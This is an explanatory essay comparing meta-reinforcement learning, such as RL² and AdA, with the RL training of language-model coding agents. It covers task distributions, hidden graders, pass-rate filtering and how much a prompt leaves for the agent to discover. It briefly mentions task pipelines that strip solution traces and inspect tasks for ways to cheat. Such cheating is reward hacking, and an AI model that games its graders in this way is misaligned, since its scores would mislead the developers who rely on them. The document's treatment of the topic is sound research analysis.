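# Does training language-model agents with reinforcement learning count as meta-reinforcement learning?

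## What meta-reinforcement learning is, and how language-model agents are trained

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on a distribution of tasks, with the aim of making it adapt quickly to new ones. Much meta-RL research uses small environments, such as slot machines, mazes and simulated robots. The agent faces many variations of a problem, and each time it has to work out from its own experience which variation it is in. Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) is more recent. Engineers apply reinforcement learning to a language model that uses tools over many turns on tasks such as fixing a bug in a software project, and a grader usually scores the result at the end.

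Meta-RL and the RL training of language-model agents both train one network on many tasks, and both produce a network that changes its behaviour during a task while its weights stay fixed. Researchers on AI risk therefore often reason about language-model agents as if they were products of meta-RL, and apply to them conclusions about what meta-RL systems learn and which goals they might come to pursue. Whether those conclusions hold for language-model agents depends on details that are easy to miss because the two share a vocabulary, starting with what counts as one task and how long the agent remembers it.

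### From one task to a distribution of tasks

Reinforcement learning describes a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the number of steps. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from a starting state to termination is an *episode*, and its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards:

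G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, while γ = 1 weights all rewards equally. The objective is usually to find a policy with the highest expected return per episode.

In many problems the agent cannot see the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by giving the agent observations that depend on the state but don't reveal all of it. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so the policy needs a memory. In a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, the memory is a vector of numbers called the hidden state. In a language model, it is the context, which is the text the model reads before it produces the next word.

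Beck and colleagues define an RL algorithm as a function that maps data from past episodes to a policy. People normally design that function by hand. Meta-RL learns all or part of it, and so has two loops. The *outer loop* is the training process that changes the agent's weights, using tasks from a distribution p(M). The *inner loop* is the trained agent's adaptation to one task. In the version relevant to language models, the inner loop runs entirely in the agent's memory and the weights don't change. Their example is a robot cook that must work in kitchens with different layouts, where pots and spices are out of sight in different places. The outer loop trains the robot in many kitchens, and in the inner loop it finds the pots in a customer's home.

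The two loops become a single problem if we treat the task's identity as part of the state. The agent then faces one large POMDP whose state is a pair (M, s), where M is the task, which stays fixed and hidden, and s is the ordinary state, which the agent can see. At each step, the agent observes s, its previous action and its previous reward.

That list has to include the reward because the reward function is one of the things a meta-RL agent does not know, and past rewards are evidence about it. In ordinary RL, only the training algorithm needs the reward, and a policy can act well without receiving it as input. The need to identify the current MDP also distinguishes meta-RL from multi-task RL, in which the agent trains on many MDPs too but receives a true description of the one it is in.

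### The RL² protocol

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, turned this idea into a concrete training procedure. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, count it as the first landmark among meta-learners that adapt through memory. The name stands for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. It goes as follows:

1. Draw an MDP from the task distribution and set the network's hidden state to its initial value.
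2. Begin an episode from a fresh starting state.
3. At every step, feed the network the current state (or an observation, where the state is only partly visible), the action it last took, the reward which that action earned, and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The network updates its hidden state and returns a probability for each possible action.
4. When the episode ends, begin another on the same MDP and leave the hidden state as it is.
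5. After n episodes, end the *trial*. Reset the hidden state and draw a new MDP.
6. Adjust the weights so as to raise the expected discounted return over the whole trial.

The last step uses an off-the-shelf RL algorithm, which is the slow learner and needs a great many trials. The fast learner is the procedure that the network's activations come to carry out during a single trial, and it keeps working after training ends and the weights are fixed. On small problems, it performed nearly as well as algorithms people had designed for those problems.

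The fourth and sixth steps matter most in combination. The hidden state survives the end of an episode, so the agent can use in the second episode what it learned in the first. Since the objective sums reward over the whole trial, a poor first episode can be worthwhile if it leads to better later ones. The procedure has no separate rule for exploration, but Duan and colleagues argue that as long as different MDPs call for different strategies, the agent has to act on its belief about which MDP it is in, and therefore use the actions, rewards and terminations it has seen.

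Their maze experiment illustrates this. The agent earns +1 for reaching a target and loses 0.04 at each time step, plus 0.001 when it hits a wall. The maze and the target's position stay fixed throughout a trial, so the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in later ones. An agent that lost its memory after each episode would have to search every time.

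Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed nearly the same method in parallel at DeepMind. They use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a "trial", and "trial" for a single choice within an episode. In their simplest experiment, they trained a recurrent network on 20,000 randomly drawn slot machines, with 100 pulls on each. The network received its last action, the last reward and the number of the pull as inputs. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new machines, where it beat two standard hand-designed algorithms. When they removed only the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance on all the slot-machine tasks.

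That result shows that the learned inner loop depended on seeing the reward. On a slot machine, the reward is the only evidence about the arms, so an agent that couldn't see it could hardly have done better than chance. But the experiment doesn't show whether the inner loop would still need to see the reward in a setting like a software project, where other observations carry some of the same information.

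In another branch of meta-RL, the agent adapts by changing its weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train a network's initial weights so that a few gradient steps on a new task are enough for good performance.

### Two arms and two pulls

A *bandit*, the standard name for a slot machine with several arms, is the smallest case that shows why the trial matters. Duan and colleagues treat each pull as one episode, so two pulls on one machine make a trial with n = 2.

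Suppose each pull pays 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.6 on every machine. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.9 on half the machines and 0.2 on the other half, and nothing on the machine shows which kind it is. The payout rate of arm 2 is the *hidden task variable*, which distinguishes one task from another and which the agent does not see at the start.

With a single pull, arm 2 is worth (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the agent should pull arm 1.

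With two pulls, arm 1 twice earns 1.2. Starting with arm 1 and then switching is worse, since the first pull teaches the agent nothing about arm 2. Now let it start with arm 2:

- With probability 0.55 the arm pays. The machine is now probably a good one (the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.82), and a second pull of arm 2 is worth 0.77. The agent stays with arm 2.
- With probability 0.45 the arm pays nothing. The chance of a good machine falls to 0.11 and a second pull of arm 2 would be worth only 0.28. The agent goes back to arm 1, worth 0.6.

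Trying arm 2 first gives an expected reward of 0.55 on the first pull and 0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.695 on the second. The expected total is 1.245, compared with 1.2 without trying arm 2. Trying it lowers the expected reward by 0.05 on the first pull but raises it by 0.095 on the second. Exploration helps here only because the agent can use the result of the first pull when choosing the second.

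The agent loses this advantage if it forgets the first pull before making the second, or remembers which arm it pulled but never observes the reward. In either case, the best it can do is 1.2. The advantage also disappears if training credits each pull only with its own reward. An opening pull of arm 2 is then credited with 0.55, compared with 0.6 for arm 1, so the outer loop will train the agent not to start with arm 2, even if it has memory and receives rewards as input.

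An agent that knew the machine's type before it started would earn more than any agent that had to explore to find it out. It would earn 1.8 on good machines and 1.2 on bad ones, or 1.5 on average. It would be solving the multi-task version of the problem, so it would have no reason to try arm 2 just to gain information.

### One rollout of a language-model agent

Reinforcement learning first became widely used in language models to train single responses, where the model reads a prompt, writes one answer and receives a score. This is a Markov decision process (MDP) with only one step. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, which draws on more than five hundred works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) model agentic RL as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The model acts over many steps, can call tools as well as write text, and observes only part of an environment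 that its actions change. In their formulation, the model can be rewarded for completing the task, for progress along the way, or both.

Coding agents are the clearest example of the procedure. In *Rufus-Air*, a technical report from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they trained one. They start from a public language model with 106 billion parameters. Before the coding-agent stage, the model has already been through pretraining on text, fine-tuning on about nine million examples (nearly half of them agent tasks) and several rounds of reinforcement learning, so it can already use tools.

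A *rollout* is one sampled run of the agent, from prompt to final score. The training system first starts a sandbox, an isolated container that holds a copy of a software project. It then gives the model a task in plain language, such as a description of a bug to fix. The model has a single tool, which runs a shell command and returns its output, any error messages and an exit code.

The model might list the files, search for the function named in the bug report, and read it. It might then write a short script that reproduces the failure, change two lines of code, and rerun the script. Each command and its output stay in the context, so the model's choice of its fortieth command can depend on the previous thirty-nine and their outputs. Chang and colleagues report episodes of tens to hundreds of tool calls.

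The environment uploads the tests into the sandbox only after the model has stopped working on the repair, then runs them on the final state of the project. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps. Because the rollout is already over, the score goes to the training algorithm and never enters the model's context for that run.

The agent does see other feedback along the way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a similar loop in which the agent works on GitHub bug reports in a sandbox without internet access. The agent reads command output, error messages, file listings, test logs and the record of its own changes. A failing test in a log is a *surrogate signal*, meaning feedback that the agent can read and that gives information about the reward but is not the reward itself. How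 much information it gives depends on how closely the tests the agent can run resemble the grader's tests.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe that gap in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. In their repository tasks, one group of tests checks the requested change and fails on the original code. The agent reads a specification of the change but sees neither these tests nor a reference solution, so it has to produce its own evidence that the repair is correct. A second group checks that existing behaviour still works. The reward is the fraction of tests in the first group that pass, so passing 3 out of 12 earns 0.25, but it is zero if the agent breaks any test in the second group.

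The weight update comes last and needs more than one rollout. At each training step, Mehta and colleagues take 16 tasks and have the model attempt each one eight times from the same prompt, without access to its other attempts. Each update makes the model's choices more likely in rollouts that scored above the others on the same task, and less likely in those that scored below. The size of this adjustment is the *group-relative advantage*. The update applies only to text the model wrote, since the training code masks out tool outputs. Each step makes two updates from its 128 rollouts. The model then starts on new tasks with slightly different weights and an empty context.

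Other recent reports describe the same pattern with different numbers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each, and defines an episode as the resolution of one software issue. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, extends the method beyond code. Its largest model is trained with separate reinforcement learning for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, in environments that include a search engine and a simulated user. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports agentic RL with contexts of up to a million tokens. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes a sandbox service for such training that ran 11,858 sandboxes at once at its peak. Such training is now routine in industry, although the public evidence comes mostly from developers who release their models.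 Chang and colleagues complain that even published reports tend to leave out details another team would need.

### The claimed correspondences

To compare the two procedures, we can treat each coding problem as a task from p(M), one rollout as a trial, and the context as the counterpart of the recurrent hidden state. A diagnostic command then resembles the first pull of arm 2, because the agent takes both steps for the information they reveal. However, the pull also gives the agent a reward that it can observe, while the command returns text and no reward.

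Beck and colleagues call meta-RL a POMDP, and Zhang and colleagues call agentic RL a POMDP, but the label is too broad to settle whether agentic RL is a form of meta-RL. In meta-RL, the hidden part is the identity of the task, which stays fixed for the whole trial and which the agent must infer to act well. In agentic RL, the hidden part is whatever the model has not yet observed about its environment. That may include something that works like a task identity, such as the cause of the bug, or it may just be files that the model has not opened.

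A group of eight rollouts on one prompt could also count as the trial. The group resembles n episodes on one MDP more closely than a single rollout does, since each rollout starts from the same state and earns its own score. But the agent carries no memory from one rollout to the next. In the bandit example, this is like making the first pull eight times, with only the weights changing afterwards.

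Hoppmann and Scholz warn that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell whether the adaptive abilities that emerge in large models are genuine meta-learning. The translation is best read as separate claims, since some could be true and others false.

| Part | Meta-RL, as in RL² | Agentic RL | Claim to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | An MDP from p(M), its identity hidden | A prompt, a sandbox and hidden tests | The collection of training problems works as a distribution of tasks that the agent has to identify |
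| Trial | n episodes on one MDP | One rollout, or the group of rollouts on one prompt | A rollout gives the agent the same chance to learn and then use what it learned |
| Memory | Hidden state, which lasts across episodes and resets between trials | Context, which lasts for one rollout | The context does the job of the hidden state |
| Reward input | The reward of every step | Command outputs and the agent's own test results, without the score | Surrogate signals can stand in for the reward |
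| Objective | Discounted return over the whole trial | Score of the finished rollout, relative to its group | Training on the final score makes early exploration pay |
| Initialization | An untrained network | A pretrained and fine-tuned language model | The outer loop, rather than pretraining, produces the ability to adapt |

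## Where the training tasks come from

In meta-RL, the outer loop draws tasks independently from one distribution, p(M), so that practice on some tasks prepares the agent for others. The tasks share structure: Beck and colleagues note that they usually have the same states and actions, and differ in their rewards, in how the environment responds to an action, and in where an episode starts. The tasks must also call for different behaviour, however many there are. This condition is easy to overlook when someone describes a large collection of coding problems as a task distribution.

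### What adaptation can add

Let V(π, M) be the expected return of policy π on task M. The most that adaptation could be worth is the gap

Δ = E[ max_π V(π, M) ] − max_π E[ V(π, M) ]

where E averages over tasks and π ranges over strategies that ignore whatever the agent finds out about its task. The first term is the return of an agent that knows each task in advance, and the second is the return of the best single strategy.

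For the two-armed machines above, Δ is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The best adaptive agent gains only 0.045 of this, because it has to explore first.

Now suppose that arm 2 pays with probability 0.5 on the good machines instead of 0.9. Arm 1, at 0.6, is then the better arm on every machine, and Δ is zero. An agent trained on a million such machines would learn to pull arm 1, and it would do as well as possible on a new machine without adapting to it.

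So success on new tasks is not enough to show that an agent has learned to adapt. Testing on new tasks is still necessary, because an agent may only remember the tasks it trained on. Hoppmann and Scholz therefore set aside whole tasks for testing, and the ORBIT experiments, which train language models on games over several episodes, use different games for training and testing.

### From slot machines to XLand

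Random bandits are the simplest of the classic distributions, since a program can draw new payout rates for every trial with very little computation. A randomly generated maze gives the agent more to discover than a few payout rates. The agent has to find a new route to the target in each maze, but it can reuse a strategy of searching without going over the same ground twice. Both distributions are still narrow, because the designer knows in advance what kind of fact the agent will have to discover.

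DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team used a much broader distribution of tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, trains in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a goal, a landscape with objects, and sometimes other players or production rules, which change what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together.

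The designers can hide a whole rule from the agent, just one of the rule's objects, or the condition that triggers the rule. AdA receives the goal but may have to experiment to find which objects combine into the one it needs, and a wrong combination can lead to a dead end. In training, it gets one to six episodes on each task and keeps its memory between episodes.

The team sampled its tasks in advance. The pool for the main single-player agent holds 25 billion of them, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Most random tasks are likely to be too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team compared uniform sampling with two automatic curricula:

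- *No-op filtering* runs the current agent on a newly sampled task, alongside a control policy that does nothing. The task enters training only if the two scores meet certain conditions, which are meant to pick out tasks the agent can learn from.
- *Prioritised level replay* keeps an archive of the most useful tasks found so far. It ranks them by an estimate of the agent's regret, meaning how far the agent falls short of the best possible return. Part of the time the agent trains on tasks from the archive. Otherwise the system evaluates a new task, which replaces the lowest-ranked one if it scores higher.

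Both curricula clearly beat uniform sampling. Prioritised replay did better than no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many episodes to adapt. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method selects for complexity directly.

The team then varied the size and complexity of the task pool. Networks of the same size scored higher on unseen tasks after training on the 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games). The difference was greater for the larger of two networks, which the team takes as a sign that large networks are prone to overfit a smaller pool. When pools of equal size were compared, low complexity limited how much a bigger network helped. The team used one random seed for each of these ablations, saying that results varied little between seeds.

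The objection about fixed strategies doesn't apply to AdA, because it scored higher on over 80% of the held-out test tasks when it got more episodes. However, even the smaller pool was huge by the standards of language-model training, so the comparison doesn't show how small a pool would make an agent memorize instead of adapt.

### How developers build tasks for language agents

XLand has no equivalent for most of the work developers want language agents to do. Each software task needs its own project, description and tests.

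Some training tasks come from public records of past software repairs. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to reported issues and rebuilds each project in a container where the tests can run. A second pipeline plants bugs in software. Alibaba generates a written description of each bug and removes the test files that trigger it, so that the agent can't take a shortcut. For *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu also used real issues, building more than 10,000 software environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. It added environments for terminal work and for making slides.

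Developers can also generate the whole environment. *Agent World Model* (2026) starts from a scenario and a set of tasks. The system designs a database to support the tasks, fills it with invented records, and writes tools that read and change those records, along with code that checks the outcome. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) is more like XLand, because it builds environments from sampled mechanisms for which a program can compute the correct answer. Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained the model in both real and synthetic environments.

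DeepSeek gives much of this work to language models. In the coding pipeline of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), one agent studies a repository, chooses a starting point and designs a task with its evaluation points. Another builds the container and removes traces that could reveal the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent corrects it and adjusts evaluation points that are too easy or too hard. DeepSeek also trains its model to construct better tasks, rewarding difficulty and correctness. It attributes essentially all the gains from this round of training to better data and environments, since it left the optimization method unchanged.

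The resulting collections vary widely in size. *EnvSched* (2026) cites 1,000 environments for Agent World Model and 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios for EnvScaler. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a pool of 37,484 tasks, including rewritten variants of the same task. In *AgentMercury* (2026), which synthesizes business scenarios, an RL run used 3,200 tasks, about 7.4% of the corpus.

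| Collection | Kind of task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AdA's larger pool | Games in a 3D world | 25 billion tasks |
| *AgentMercury* | Business scenarios | About 43,000 tasks |
| *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* | Terminal work | 37,484 tasks |
| *GLM-5* | Software issues | Over 10,000 environments |
| *K2-Horizon*, knowledge-work stage | Office documents and files | 5,600 tasks |
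| *Agent World Model* | Tools backed by a database | 1,000 environments |

These figures count different things. An environment can hold many tasks, and 10,000 tasks from ten repositories are less varied than 10,000 from a thousand. The number of sandboxes is even less informative, because a group of rollouts on a single task needs many of them. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article, gives a figure of 51 million sandboxes for Moonshot's newer model.

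AdA's pool is so large partly because it combines many worlds with many games. Developers of language agents can do something similar on a small scale by varying the interface. In its search and knowledge-work stages, *K2-Horizon* randomizes the names of the tools, the names of their parameters and the wording of the instructions. Memorizing one set of commands would fail under another, so the agent has to read the descriptions it gets. All rollouts on one prompt use the same version so that the comparison between them is fair.

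Prompts repeat in two ways. Within one update, the agent attempts each prompt several times. K2-Horizon uses 8 to 128 attempts per prompt, depending on the domain. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts, drawn from coding, general office workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity. A prompt can also return in a later update, once the training run has gone through the whole pool. K2-Horizon's knowledge-work stage uses 64 of its 5,600 tasks at a time, so it would go through them all in about 88 updates. At Xiaomi's batch size, a pool of 10,000 tasks would last fewer than seven updates. By contrast, the AgentMercury run stopped after 200 updates with most of the corpus unused.

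OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not disclose how many environments and prompts they use to train their strongest models, how they divide these between domains, how often they repeat a prompt, or which tasks they discard. Claims about those models' task distributions are therefore extrapolations, mostly from open-weight models.

### Filtering by pass rate

Many of these tasks contribute nothing to a given update. If all eight rollouts on a prompt succeed, or all eight fail, every rollout in the group has the same score, so the group-relative advantage is zero. The developers of K2-Horizon and MiMo-V2.6 drop such groups. K2-Horizon's developers also sample extra prompts to keep the batch full.

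Some filtering happens before training starts. For its single-turn reasoning stage, K2-Horizon's developers ran the starting model eight times on each problem, removed the problems it solved seven or eight times, and kept the 7,500 hardest of the rest. *DIVE* (2026), a method for synthesizing tool-use tasks, similarly keeps only "frontier tasks", on which the model's success rate falls within a learnable range.

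The filter that operates during training has a simple form when rewards are pass or fail. If the agent solves a task with probability q and makes G independent attempts, the group survives with probability

w = 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

With eight attempts, a task that the agent solves half the time is kept 99% of the time. A task with a 10% success rate is kept 57% of the time, and one with a 1% success rate only 8%. Success rates of 90% and 99% give the same figures as 10% and 1%. The agent in effect trains on p(M) multiplied by w, the probability that a task is kept, and rescaled. This distribution changes with the policy because w depends on the success rate q. A hard task is mostly dropped at first, is often kept while the agent is learning it, and is mostly dropped again once the agent solves it reliably. The way developers normalize advantages further changes how much each task counts.

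In meta-RL, such a shift can change which behaviour is best. On the original two-armed machines, starting with arm 2 and switching after a failure earns 0.72 + 1.05g, where g is the fraction of machines that are good. When half are good, this is 1.245, which is more than the 1.2 from pulling arm 1 twice. Suppose a filter then removes a fifth of the good machines because the agent already does well on them. Good machines now make up 44% of the training set, and trying arm 2 first earns only 1.187. The outer loop would train the agent to stop exploring, even though the mix of machines it will meet later has not changed.

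Developers can control part of this drift. MiMo-V2.6 has a "Sample Mixer" that keeps the proportions of different kinds of task steady within each batch, even though some kinds take longer or fail more often. The selection of tasks within each kind can still change.

Technical failures can have a similar effect. K2-Horizon's developers drop a whole group of rollouts if the infrastructure fails during any of them, and they note that such failures are related to behaviour such as long episodes or heavy tool use. If each rollout on some task had an independent 2% chance of crashing, a group of 32 would be kept 52% of the time. The filter therefore probably removes long tasks more often than short ones.

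AdA's curricula also favour tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, so a changing task distribution does not by itself distinguish agentic RL from meta-RL. The important difference is when each measures that ability. AdA's prioritised replay ranks a task by the agent's regret in the *last* episode, after it has had a chance to adapt. Pass-rate filtering uses separate attempts, each starting with an empty context. If the agent always fails a task at first but could solve it on a third try by remembering the first two, a pass-rate filter would drop the task as impossible, while AdA's curriculum could keep it as a good test of adaptation.

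AdA's developers could also draw on billions of tasks, whereas a developer with a few thousand may run short of ones at the right level. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) addresses this by rewriting tasks to suit the current policy. It can make a task harder, vary it, or turn one that is too hard into a simpler bridge task. This is closer to an automatic curriculum than filtering is, because it creates tasks at the agent's level as well as selecting them.

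### Memorizing tasks or learning to adapt

The clearest evidence that the number of tasks can determine what kind of solution a network learns comes from supervised learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Each task was a hidden vector of weights. The network read some inputs with their noisy outputs and had to predict the output for another input.

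When the training pool held few weight vectors, the network's predictions matched a Bayesian calculation restricted to those vectors, so it did badly on new ones. Past a certain pool size, its predictions came close to those of ridge regression, a standard method that also works for vectors outside the pool. The network used its context in both cases, but it learned a procedure that worked on new tasks only when the pool was large enough.

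Later work makes the transition look less abrupt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses random chains that generate sequences as its tasks. Above roughly 256 chains, the network could memorize only some of them, and an extrapolation suggests that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) keeps the total amount of training data fixed and spreads it over 24 to 192 tasks. More tasks narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and new tasks, although for one of the two learners this was partly because accuracy on the familiar tasks fell. These task counts come from small models and artificial problems, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the 5,600 tasks in a K2-Horizon stage.

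For language models trained with RL, some of the evidence that more varied training tasks improve generalization is weak. *Forge* (2026), which trains models on optimization problems without an agentic environment, reports a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar problems after training on ten kinds of task and 53.0 after three, though the ten-task run had less than a third as much data per task.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with code, software repair, web use and app control, and separately varied the number of environments, tasks and rollouts per task. Their loss, −log(success rate), falls towards a floor, and its distance from that floor shrinks in proportion to D^−α, where D is the quantity they increase. With a larger α, each doubling of D removes a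 larger fraction of the remaining distance.

They then split environment variety into "worlds" and "structure". A world is a distinct repository, app or website, while structure includes the available tools and the format of the test output. The exponent was 0.44 for worlds, 0.28 for structure, about 0.25 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated rollouts. Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the loss above the floor, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for rollouts. With few environments, adding tasks gave almost no benefit.

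Their software experiment shows the effect most clearly. They kept the total at 64 environments but replaced 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories. With the same compute, success on repositories the agent had never seen rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. This suggests that the size of a task pool can be misleading unless we also know how many separate worlds it covers.

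He and colleagues found smooth curves, with no threshold at which agents switch from memorizing to adapting. Their measure also could not easily identify such a threshold. In the regression experiments, the researchers could calculate what a memorizing network would predict and compare that with the real network's predictions, but there is no such formula for an agent that has memorized repositories. An agent could succeed more often on new repositories because it adapts better within the rollout, or because it has a fixed routine for finding and fixing bugs that works more widely. To tell these apart, we would need to know what the agent has to discover after reading its prompt, and whether it acts differently once it has.

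## Tasks stated in words and tasks the agent must discover

A language agent starts each rollout with a prompt, whereas an RL² agent starts each trial with no description of its task. If the prompt described the task completely, the language agent would not have the problem that meta-RL solves.

### When a description is enough

Beck and colleagues treat multi-task RL, where the agent receives a true description of its task, as an easier version of meta-RL. If the agent in the POMDP with state (M, s) receives a description d that determines M, it sees the whole state. The POMDP then becomes an ordinary MDP, and the best action depends only on d and s. A policy π(a | s, d) can therefore do as well as any policy that also remembers earlier steps.

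An agent that isn't given d needs memory. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for sequence prediction in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. They show that if a hidden variable determines the data, a predictor without memory cannot in general match the best predictor, however powerful its network is.

Some task descriptions distinguish the training tasks but are useless on new ones. Beck and colleagues give the example of a code that numbers the tasks. An agent can learn what to do in task 12 by training on it, but it can't infer what to do from the label "task 613" if it never trained on that task. A meta-RL agent could still work out task 613 by interacting with it.

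A prompt in plain language is much more informative than a number, but it can still leave out most of what the agent needs. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ORBIT, uses a maze as one of its test tasks. From the prompt, the agent learns that it must reach the goal in as few moves as possible and which neighbouring cells are open. The prompt contains no map, so the agent still has to discover how to reach the goal.

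### Goal, environment and grader

In an MDP, the reward function defines the goal. In agentic RL, a person or a model writes the goal in words, and a separate grader computes the reward. It therefore helps to split a task into its goal, its environment dynamics (what the environment contains at the start and how it responds to actions) and its grader. Three typical tasks show how much of each part a prompt reveals.

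| Task | Goal | Environment | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug described in an issue report | Mostly revealed, though the report may describe the fault better than the wanted behaviour | Mostly hidden: the agent has to find the relevant files, the cause and a way to run the code | Hidden: tests that run after the repair |
| Order the cheapest blue jacket in size M from a simulated shop | Almost fully revealed | Mostly hidden: the agent learns the stock and the checkout steps by browsing | Hidden, but easy to predict: a check for the right order |
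| Write a report on why a bee population is declining | Only the topic; length, depth and emphasis stay open | Mostly hidden: the agent has to search for sources and read them | Hidden: a rubric that a model uses to score the report |

All three prompts leave the agent much to discover about the environment. They differ more in how well the agent could predict its score from the goal. The shopping task has few reasonable interpretations, but two competent researchers could write very different reports on bees and disagree about which deserves the higher score.

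Some hidden facts about an environment also last longer than others. The cause of a bug stays the same until the agent fixes it, but the state of a program the agent has started changes from one command to the next. Beck and colleagues describe a version of meta-RL, the meta-POMDP, in which only part of the hidden state stays constant throughout a trial. The meta-POMDP fits a coding sandbox better than the simple bandit does.

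### How much remains hidden

The *residual uncertainty* after the agent reads a prompt x is the entropy of the tasks that are still possible:

H(M | x) = −Σ p(M | x) log₂ p(M | x)

The conditional entropy H(M | prompt) is the average of this quantity over prompts. It is 0 bits if the prompt always determines the task, and 1 bit if it always leaves two equally likely tasks.

Suppose an agent is prompted to repair a service on a server. The server has one of two equally likely configurations, each needing a different repair, and the agent can submit only once. If it submits without checking the configuration, it succeeds half the time. Running one diagnostic command first reveals the configuration, which removes the 1 bit of uncertainty and raises the success rate from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5.

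If the prompt names the configuration, the agent doesn't need the command to succeed. Training on such prompts therefore gives the outer loop no reward signal that favors running the command, and even a small penalty for long rollouts would train the agent to skip it.

A prompt can also contain a hint. If the hint is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. An agent that follows the hint succeeds 90% of the time, so the command adds 0.1 to its success rate.

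Entropy alone doesn't measure how useful exploration is. If the same repair worked for both configurations, the agent would still lack 1 bit of information, but it wouldn't need it. Some uncertainty also matters a great deal even though the agent can't reduce it. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a log file, and the grader accepts only a count per machine or only a count per error, with equal probability. If no command reveals which one the grader accepts, the agent succeeds half the time however long it explores. If the folder also held an earlier summary, and such summaries matched the grader's choice 90% of the time, the agent could raise its success rate to 90% by finding it and using the same format.

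Not every command reduces uncertainty about the task. If a prompt contains a complete program and asks for its output, no uncertainty remains, because the prompt determines the answer. An agent may still run the program because it can't reliably work out the output by reasoning alone. A long series of commands is therefore weak evidence that an agent is identifying its task, since it may be using some of them only to calculate.

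### Uncertainty that comes from limited training

Even a task that seems fully observable can have something hidden from the agent, because the agent trains on a finite number of tasks. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) makes this argument using what it calls the *epistemic POMDP*.

An agent's training experience D may be consistent with many MDPs that require different behaviour on a new task. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) models the new task as a draw from the posterior p(M | D), the distribution over MDPs given that experience. The agent sees the state but not which M it is in, so the problem is a POMDP even if each M is fully observable on its own. If the prior is correct, the agent's expected return on new tasks equals its expected return in this POMDP.

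In one of the paper's examples, the agent plays a game where it guesses what an image shows and guesses again if it was wrong. Suppose the agent has 20 guesses and loses 1 point for each wrong one. Based on its training, there is a 60% chance that a new image shows a "shirt" and a 40% chance that it shows a "coat".

- An agent that remembers its guesses tries "shirt" and then "coat". It loses 0.4 points on average.
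- An agent that repeats its best guess every time loses all 20 points whenever the image shows a coat, or 8 points on average.
- An agent without memory can limit the damage by guessing at random. With the best choice of odds, it loses about 1 point.

However, an agent can learn the label of every training image, and then it never guesses wrong and has no reason to learn what to do after a mistake. The paper proposes training several policies on different subsets of the training tasks, so that their disagreements show what remains uncertain after training. On Procgen, a set of generated video games, this improved performance on new levels after training on 200 levels. The problem does not arise if one policy is optimal in every MDP consistent with D.

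The argument applies to language agents because their training pools are finite and users bring them new repositories and websites. Pretraining narrows the posterior, since a model trained on thousands of Python projects can often predict where the tests are. But the model can't learn what is in a private repository from pretraining.

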